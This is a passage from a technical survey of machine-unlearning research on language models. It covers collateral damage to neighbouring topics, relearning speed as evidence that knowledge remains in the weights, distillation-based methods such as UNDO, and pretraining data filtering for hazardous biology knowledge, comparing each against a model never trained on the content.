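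Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how far the damage spreads. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then unlearned each set separately and compared perplexity before and after on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic and on passages about the other nine topics. For one method they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages. These are the results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B:

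| | Forget set | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | 5.20× | 3.80× | 2.42× |
| Fall in question accuracy, in percentage points | 9.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Gradient ascent more than doubled perplexity on other topics but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in the model's predictions. It was run without a retain loss, so these figures show the damage without that protection. NPO and a third method, UNDIAL, did far less damage, raising perplexity on the forget set by 5% to 65%. Average damage still declined with distance for all three methods on both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

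*RippleBench* (2025) finds a similar pattern in models that have unlearned hazardous biology. Accuracy drops on topics close to the unlearned one and, for nearly all methods, recovers on more distant topics. Earlier reports on the same methods had found only minimal losses on MMLU.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before running any unlearning. From 80 features of the texts, such as length and similarity, they predicted how much of the forgetting would leak to a given set of passages:

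$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the other passages})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

A value of 0 means no leakage and 1 means equal damage. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The predictor's most useful feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). On topics left out of its training, the best version of the predictor explained between 53% and 87% of the variation, depending on the model and method. In a control experiment on Llama, rank correlations were only moderate, between 0.54 and 0.59. The predictor is therefore better suited to choosing which forget sets to test first than to replacing the tests.

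### Knowledge holes

An average over topics can miss isolated failures. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. For one set, called adjacent, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For the other, called latent, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, with a bonus for variety. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer.

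A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer:

| | MMLU, before and after | Average adjacent grade, before and after | Adjacent answers graded 1 | Latent answers graded 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 53.5%, 51.6% | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with retain training | 53.5%, 53.6% | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

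The search behind the 98.7% figure kept only questions that had already produced the worst possible result, and the final set for RMU had just 75 of them. The figure therefore shows that RMU can ruin harmless answers, but it is weak evidence of how often a user would see this happen. The adjacent questions are better evidence of frequency because nobody selected them for failure, and almost half of the RMU model's answers to them still got the lowest grade. For example, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

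The gradient-ascent and NPO runs made answers to the adjacent questions much worse, even though they used low-rank edits (rank 32). Their retain set was also narrow, just the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Their TruthfulQA scores still rose slightly after unlearning.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair a model that had been trained to unlearn harmful answers with a variant of gradient ascent. Fine-tuning it with a KL loss on the failed questions returned the adjacent grade to 7.2 but raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 90%. Ordinary training on good answers instead raised that share to 10%. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. After each of three rounds, another search found new questions on which at least 87% of answers got the lowest grade.

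### When the original is the wrong target

These studies of language models mostly compare the unlearned model with the original. Gibberish about plant pigments is a failure by any standard, but a smaller change on a neighbouring topic may be correct, because a never-trained model would also know less there. Suppose a developer removes every paper about one toxin:

| Prompt | Original model | Never-trained model | Do the targets agree? |
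|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | Paris | Paris | Yes |
| Plant pigments, after a mention of the toxin | Chlorophyll | Chlorophyll | Yes |
| How related toxins enter cells | Detailed, partly from the removed papers | Less certain | No |
| The toxin itself | Detailed | A guess or an admission of ignorance | No |

In the first two rows, the developer can make the retain loss as strong as the training allows. In the third row, a strong retain loss does harm. If the original model answers correctly 80% of the time and the never-trained model 55%, a model that perfectly preserves the original's behaviour is correct 25 points too often, and a detector could identify it from one answer 62.5% of the time. Training towards both targets with equally weighted forward KL would produce the average, 67.5%, which matches neither model.

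*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that performance drops more on retain examples closer to the forget set, and therefore samples those examples more often during training. This is a good remedy for questions like the one about chlorophyll. For questions about related toxins, it would push the model harder to match the original, which knows more about them than a model that never learned the content.

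Dolgova and Stich avoid the confusion by counting as damage only what retraining would have preserved. They removed half of the training photographs of couches from a classifier for 100 kinds of object and measured accuracy afterwards:

| | All new photographs | New photographs of couches | Removed photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained | 72.1% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5% | 32.0% | 70.6% |
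| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 67.6% | 58.6% | 79.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8% | 43.0% | 53.4% |

Influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of the removed examples on the weights, nearly matched retraining overall but was 17.6 points too low on new couches. Fine-tuning on the retain set was 9 points too high. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, and a short run may leave much of the removed photographs' effect in place. The loss itself doesn't favour the original model in principle, since a model trained without those photographs minimises the same cross-entropy on the retain set.

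### Finding the boundary

For linear regression, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive exactly where the two targets diverge. For an input $a$, with $f_0$ for the original model and $f_N$ for the never-trained one,

$$f_N(a) - f_0(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in F} K_{aj}\,e_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $F$ is the forget set and $e_j$ is the original model's prediction for removed example $j$ minus the correct value. The leverage $K_{aj}$ is large when input $a$ and example $j$ point in similar directions that few retained examples cover. Removing a single example with an error of −0.5 should shift the prediction by −0.2 for an input with $K/n = 0.4$, and by −0.005 for one with $K/n = 0.01$. A retain loss that pulls predictions towards the original model's is therefore right for the second input, but it opposes the shift that the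 first should have.

The formula needs only the original model and the data, but for a language model it is at best an approximation. Zhao and colleagues computed a simplified version for a 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU and used it to rank the retain examples that unlearning would disturb most. The rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.49, about as good as those of simpler scores such as the loss on each example, and the method could not yet predict the size of the change. Their test also measured how unlearning methods go wrong, not how far retraining would move each answer.

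A developer could test this more directly by training several small models with the content and several without it, then comparing their answers to each prompt. If the two groups differ no more than models within the same group do, the original model is a safe target for that prompt. Otherwise, the developer needs a separate target, such as the small-model corrections from the previous section.

Local Teacher Distillation, the method in the last row of the couch table, produces such targets with less compute. Dolgova and Stich train a small classifier on the retained photographs most similar to the removed ones and use its predictions as labels for the removed photographs. This teacher recognised 47.9% of the removed couches, almost the same as the retrained classifier's 47.4%. A teacher trained on randomly chosen retained photographs recognised only 0.3%.

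Small language models may still put the boundary in the wrong place. A large model might infer how related toxins enter cells from the remaining biology texts, while a small one could answer only if it had been trained on the removed papers. Based on the small models' results, the developer would then treat the question as a conflict and remove an ability that a large model would have had even without training on those papers.

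## Why identical outputs can hide knowledge in the weights

Suppose a developer knew exactly how a model that never learned the content would answer every prompt, and trained the original model to give the same answers. An observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two models apart. But someone with access to the weights could fine-tune the retrained model on the removed content and measure how quickly it learns. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows that this measurement can distinguish two models with nearly identical outputs.

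### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (not the group that created MUSE) made a small model unlearn Korean. They pretrained the original 100-million-weight model on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The never-trained model had the same design but was trained only on the English text. The small size made it practical to use the ideal matching objective, with a real never-trained model as the target.

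They then distilled the never-trained model into two students, training each to reproduce its token probabilities. One student began as the original model and the other began with random weights. After one full pass through the English and Korean dataset, both had a KL divergence from the never-trained model close to zero.

Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the never-trained model on Korean for 500 steps. This took about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's pretraining. The outcome depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so they tried ten rates and took the best result at each step. The student that began with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the never-trained model, while the student that began as the original model learned it much faster.

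The arithmetic version used models with 300 million weights. The original model trained on English mixed with equations and short word problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The never-trained model's data had no multiplication or division. After matching, the student that began as the original again relearned the missing operations much faster than the other two models. Even the never-trained model reached about 50% accuracy under the strongest attack, because the fine-tuning itself taught it multiplication. The evidence of hidden knowledge is therefore the difference in speed.

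The student with random weights is a control for the effect of the starting weights. Both students matched the target almost perfectly, so the large difference in their relearning speeds is much more likely to come from their starting weights than from small remaining differences in their outputs. But both experiments are small, and Korean made up half of the pretraining text, so the gap could be quite different for a few documents unlearned from a large model.

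### How weights can differ when outputs agree

Matching a model's outputs on a set of prompts constrains what it computes on those prompts, but even a match on every possible prompt would be compatible with many different weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights and turns an input $x$ into the output $abx$. The weight $a$ represents how strongly an early layer picks out something useful, and $b$ how much a later layer uses it. If $b$ is zero, the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of $a$.

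Suppose two networks each output $abx$ for an input $x$. The never-trained network has $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0$, and the unlearned network has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Both output 0 for every input, so prompting can't distinguish them. If we train each one to output 1 for the input 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $b$ by $0.1a$. The output becomes $0.1a^2$, which is 0.1 for the unlearned network and 0.00001 for the never-trained one. The unlearned network gets halfway to the target in 6 steps, while the never-trained network takes more than 50.

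Further output matching would not fix this. Once $b$ is zero, the matching loss and its gradient are also zero, so training stops without reducing $a$.

Real networks are far more complicated than this example, but larger networks have the same freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which extend the example to many weights and layers, and shows that their weights and internal activations can change continuously while the outputs stay the same. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that unlearned models can satisfy output-based metrics while their activations still contain recoverable information from the forget set. It recommends comparing those activations with a retrained model's.

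### Relearning speed as a trace

Golatkar and colleagues required that no function of the weights distinguish an unlearned model from one never trained on the content. Relearning speed is such a function, so the student that began as the original model fails their definition, even though it would pass a test of its answers alone. Anyone who downloads the weights can measure relearning speed, and perhaps customers can too if the developer lets them fine-tune a hosted model.

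In image classifiers, the trace can appear without any further training on the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about the images. The distance between a classifier's weights and the original's also predicted how well it resisted this recovery.

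*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives further evidence that learning speed reflects stored information, from language models learning the identifiers of medical terms. By the tenth pass over the data, the model had finished learning the terms for which it had hidden prior knowledge, but it was still learning others at the twentieth. Hidden knowledge was the strongest predictor of fast learning.

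However, relearning speed has to be compared with a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that recovery after a given number of steps does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. In TOFU, the baseline is a retrained model, which *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* uses in its relearning test. Content that a large model learned in pretraining usually has no such baseline.

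*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores methods by how long a model takes to relearn the forgotten data, and proposes a method that lengthens this delay. A longer delay does not always bring the model closer to one that never saw the content, because the unlearned model can end up relearning more slowly than that model would learn.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

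Deeb and Roger get around the missing baseline by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting the other. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

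Their test estimates whether such information remains:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of major events, and divide them into five parts of 157 questions.
2. Unlearn all five parts, using plain sentences that state the facts.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on multiple-choice questions from four of the parts.
4. Test it on the fifth part.

The four parts do not contain the answers to the fifth, so good accuracy on the fifth means the answers were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They used three sets of facts learned in pretraining: historical years, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. When unlearning did little harm to other knowledge, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that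 the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

Guessing inflates this rate somewhat. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which keeps about 80% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

The results differed for the birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. That may be close to complete removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Success on fine-tuned content, as in TOFU and MUSE, may therefore overstate how well a method removes content learned in pretraining.

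A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as programming.

Later papers have adopted the test and proposed methods that do better on it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of split and two of the same datasets. *RepSelect* (2026) measures the fall in the probability of the removed answers after an attack. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, its fall was 4 to 40 times larger than the best competing method's. On one dataset, however, the fall was only 13% per token. Over a 50-token answer, that compounds to about 0.1% of the original probability. Whether this is low enough depends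 on the probability a never-trained model would assign to the answer.

Making unlearning more robust can also reduce a model's other abilities. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a stronger penalty made unlearned models harder to attack, but beyond a certain strength it made them less accurate on questions they should still be able to answer.

Tests can also overstate how much knowledge a model recovers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors and found that accuracy rose on questions about other TOFU authors, although facts about one person should not help with another. For WMDP, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine. In the rest, the model contradicted itself or produced degenerate text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*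 (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning data can restore forgotten content mainly because its sentences are structured like that content, and less because they share its topic.

An experimenter can account for much of this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the content and counting only how much more the unlearned model recovers.

### Distilling into a fresh network

If the inherited weights are the problem, a developer can discard them. Lee, Foote and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. They used the unlearned model as the teacher because a developer wouldn't have a model that was never trained on the content to be forgotten. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every token on forget-set text. In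 both the Korean and the arithmetic experiments, the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model never trained on the content.

How well distillation works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills to be removed, and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction, the skills to be kept, to 62%. MaxEnt did better on both, with 1.3% and 80%. The student distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) similarly reports that a student whose teacher had been unlearned with gradient ascent forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge.

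Distillation also copies traces visible in the teacher's outputs. After MaxEnt, the teacher's loss on Korean was 12.4, almost the same as for a uniform guess over its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. A model trained only on English would be unlikely to guess so evenly, because its training makes some tokens much more probable than others. The distilled student could therefore lack Korean as thoroughly as the never-trained model and still be recognisable from its response to one Korean prompt. To remove both traces, the developer would need a teacher whose outputs resemble a never-trained model's, perhaps one built with the small-model corrections described earlier.

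Research on subliminal learning suggests another reason to use fresh weights. A student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. This requires the two models to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill could spread in the same way. The teacher had learned a task whose answers were sets of four integers. The student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for continuations of unrelated word lists, after a filter had removed digits and words from the task. It then accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens accounted for none. Full probabilities on harmless text can therefore carry part of a hidden skill into a related student, so distilling into a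 copy of the original model calls for caution.

### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Distillation into random weights took as many training steps as pretraining in these experiments. To reduce this, Lee, Foote and colleagues proposed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The damaged weights are

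$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those that normally start a training run, and $\beta$ scales this noise. The mixing parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the old weights entirely. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.212$. At this setting, most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weights. In their tests, $\alpha$ affected robustness much more than $\beta$ did.

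The repair continues until the student regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

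The computation figures count training steps, but each distillation step also requires the teacher to process the text. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds about a third to the step's computation. With equal batch sizes, 60% to 80% of the steps would then take roughly 80% to 107% of the computation. The small number of labels may therefore be UNDO's larger practical advantage.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

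For a more realistic test, Lee, Foote and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights. They unlearned the WMDP subjects with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no added noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, even against the most effective of several attacks. But it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

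Stronger damage was not usable, as the MMLU scores after repair show:

| Mixing parameter $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---:|---:|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.60 | 25% |

Gemma did no better than guessing at 0.60, the setting they chose for comparing UNDO with other methods on Korean and arithmetic. They attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining. At the same setting, repairing the Korean and arithmetic models took about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data. For Gemma, those shares would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the repair used. The WMDP results are therefore good evidence that mild damage slows relearning, but they don't show whether UNDO can approach a never-trained model at this scale, and there was no never-trained Gemma for comparison.

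### Would a filter work equally well?

Critics have questioned whether unlearning is necessary before distillation. A developer could train a classifier on the few labelled examples used for unlearning, use it to remove hazardous text from the distillation data, and distil the original model on the rest. An RMU model may already act much like such a classifier combined with the original model, producing noise on text it classifies as hazardous and the original predictions on other text. If so, distilling it would be an indirect way of filtering the data.

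The UNDO team replied that the original model's probabilities can reveal removed facts even on harmless text. Suppose a company has laboratories in two towns, and the developer wants to remove the location of the second. A sentence about the first laboratory passes the filter, but when the original model predicts the town's name, it also gives some probability to the second town. The student can learn the location from that probability. An unlearned teacher should no longer reveal it. The team added that a developer can check and repeat the unlearning before paying for distillation, whereas a filter's effects are uncertain until the training run is over.

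Their preliminary tests support each side in part. In an experiment with simple children's stories, filtering the distillation data did not keep the unwanted ability out of the student. Filtering worked better for Korean, which appears in very different contexts from English. Unlearning before distillation also failed in one case, where a teacher had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees but its student was still vulnerable to relearning. They had not tested whether an RMU model acts as a filter.

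Pretraining a new model directly on the filtered text removes the leak through the teacher's probabilities. That model has no teacher and no inherited weights, so any remaining knowledge must come from text the filter missed or from what the model can infer.

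## Whether filtering pretraining data leaves fewer traces

Filtering pretraining data removes the unwanted text before training starts, so the developer never has to change a finished model. The model never trains on the documents the filter catches, which is the condition unlearning tries to imitate. But real filters miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones, and developers usually replace the removed text with other text. An observer might notice the effects of any of these.

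### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from the web. The last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, mixed new web text with scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The aim was a model without the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. The full filter works in three steps:

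1. A large language model reads papers on the unwanted subjects and lists their technical terms. After a second check, and after dropping terms that are common in harmless biology, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searches every document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this step because they contained too few of them.
3. A small classifier reads the other documents in chunks and rejects a document if any chunk looks unsafe.

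The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain listed terms. The "strong" filter omits the classifier and removes all documents the keyword search flags, which were 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter also uses keywords alone in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where this filter removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, even with the classifier in both stages.

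O'Brien and colleagues noticed that WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer earns 46%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options together, and the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to each answer separately. Chance is 25% on both versions and on MMLU. LAMBADA, the last column, asks for the final word of a passage:

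| | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately. They scored higher when the options were shown, perhaps partly because some test-taking tricks still worked after the clean-up. Lack of practice with the format does not explain why they scored below the unfiltered model, because extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two points each.

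The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers from WMDP's biology forget set. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains small add-on matrices until the activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Across this and other attacks on a model's weights or activations, the filtered models were the most resistant in all but one case. Circuit breaking did better when the attacker instead put worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Recovery without relevant training is good evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering kept most of it out.

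A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. This is a weakness of filtering if the developer wants to prevent misuse, but it is desirable if the goal is to match a never-trained model, since a model that never learned a subject can still use a text about it.

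### A much smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. (This is a different group from the one that built detectors for RMU and NPO.) The researchers used a small fine-tuned classifier to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

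Filtering the pretraining data lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

An observer who knew both models' accuracies would need the answers to about 2,800 questions to tell Anthropic's filtered model from the unfiltered one 95% of the time. For the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, with the answers scored separately, about 160 would be enough. Anthropic's filtered model is harder to recognise only because its filter had less effect.

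The experiment also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. On artificial test documents, a large prompted model classified slightly better than the small fine-tuned one. But when Chen, Tucker and colleagues added the large model as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real pretraining text.

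### Filtering single tokens, and answers that fall apart

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one sentence in a document about farming covers treating an infection. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights without losing knowledge of biology. A classifier first labels each token as medical or not. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model does not read it.

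Removal had the stronger effect. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had another language model judge the answers. Compared with the unfiltered model, token filtering made the answers three to four times less coherent and relevant, and ten to twenty times less correct. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Answers to non-medical instructions were almost as good as the unfiltered model's.

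A model that was never trained on a subject may not write fluently about it. Gibberish on a single subject shows that the model is unusual, but it does not prove that anyone edited it. Training an unlearned model to write smoothly about the missing subject could even make it less like a model that never learned the subject.

How far this applies to larger models is unclear. The models tested were small, and removing every medical word is more drastic than filtering documents, which damaged the answers less. A large model trained on plenty of neighbouring biology would probably behave more like the never-trained TOFU models, which invented fluent answers, but finding out would require training one.

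### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Both kinds of filter depend on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead train on all the data and steer the unwanted knowledge into weights that they can switch off afterwards. In each layer they reserve 64 neurons and one attention head (a layer has several such heads, which work in parallel). What happens during training depends on the label of the text:

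- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved weights count as zero and only the other weights change.
- On all remaining text, the model trains normally.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

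The main advantage of reserving weights for unwanted text is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled unwanted text mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. A model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens kept only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

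They also trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table gives the amount of biology text that each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---:|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
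| Removable weights | 92 million |

The model with removable weights resembles a filtered one in relearning speed, but it has other traces that a filtered model lacks. Anyone who downloads it can see that the weights of one attention head and 64 neurons in every layer are all zero. Zeroing these weights also gives words related to the removed content extremely low probabilities, so Shilov and colleagues had to train a correction to the logits before their loss figures were meaningful. In the Spanish experiment, the token embeddings also learned from Spanish text, and they were not removed.

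In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtering and RMU depended heavily on the type of filter. Their largest model needed 1.5 times as many medical tokens to recover after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after removal. The RMU model began with by far the worst predictions of medical text and then improved almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. Someone able to fine-tune a model could therefore recognise RMU from the shape of its learning curve, without knowing how quickly a never-trained model learns.

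### Behaviour that only an edit produces

A filtered model has never been trained to make particular answers less probable. Unlearning often lowers their probability too far, and *Compared to What?* (2026) measures by how much. It compares models that know certain facts about people, such as a city, with models that suppress the facts, models that have unlearned them and matched models that never learned them. In the version based on GPT-2, the model that never learned the facts gave the true answer an average log-probability of −9.0. Two models unlearned with NPO averaged −33 and −36, so they made a typical true answer more than ten billion times less probable than the model that never learned it did.

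Part of that drop was general damage, but the part specific to the forgotten people was still 8 to 10 nats, a factor of about 3,000 or more. The test flagged every unlearned model on both architectures it covered, including some that had passed activation tests. It requires only the probability of the answer and, for comparison, a model that was never taught the facts. A model should pass if nothing in its training would make it rank the true city above or below the others, and filtering produces such a model by default.

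The wording of a refusal can also be a trace of unlearning. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* sorts the phrases that unlearned models use when they decline to answer, and finds that the most common ones attribute the refusal to a gap in the training data. An ordinary model seldom has grounds to describe its training set so exactly. Filtering does not train a model to use such phrases, although later chat training could.

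An observer can also put the missing information in the prompt and test whether the model uses it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered questions from a supplied abstract, but the filtered models with circuit breaking did not. Failure to use a passage that contains the answer is therefore a sign of an edit, at least for methods that scramble the model's activations on a subject. The test needs only one prompt and no comparison model.

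### The gap, and what fills it

Filtering does not hide the gap in a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the version of WMDP with separately scored answers, and these scored between 36% and 50%. A model that performs about as well as similar models on everything else but at chance on virology stands out. How suspicious this looks depends on the content. Most models have no information about most private people, so one more missing person attracts no attention, but the absence of a whole branch of biology suggests that someone left it out deliberately.

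However, the gap is less useful to an attacker than the same gap in an unlearned model. In a well-filtered model, it reveals only the developer's choice of training data, and the attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

Token-level filtering may leave a more specific trace. Removal replaces medical words with a placeholder token, which stays in the model's vocabulary. Someone who can put that token into a prompt could check whether the model continues as if in the middle of a medical text. Loss masking needs no placeholder, but it leaves medical words in the model's context without training the model to produce them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the model might form useful internal representations of those words.

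The text that makes up the shortfall can leave marks as well, and developers have done this in several ways:

- The models in *Deep Ignorance* went through slightly more than one pass of the filtered data to reach 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter meant that roughly 9% of the remaining text appeared twice, which could make it a little more familiar to the model.
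- For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the keyword search had flagged and the classifier had approved. This kept up the share of science but increased the share of near misses.
- Anthropic's larger pool avoids both effects, provided that the developer has spare text of the same kind.
- O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding papers that a language model had rewritten with false information and some invented words. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and a model that repeated one of the invented words would give itself away.

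These choices show that the idea of a never-trained model is ambiguous. Training "in the same way but without the content" can mean training on less text, on repeated text or on other text, and each produces a slightly different model. A filtered model matches its reference perfectly only if both handle the missing text in the same way.

### Misses and false alarms

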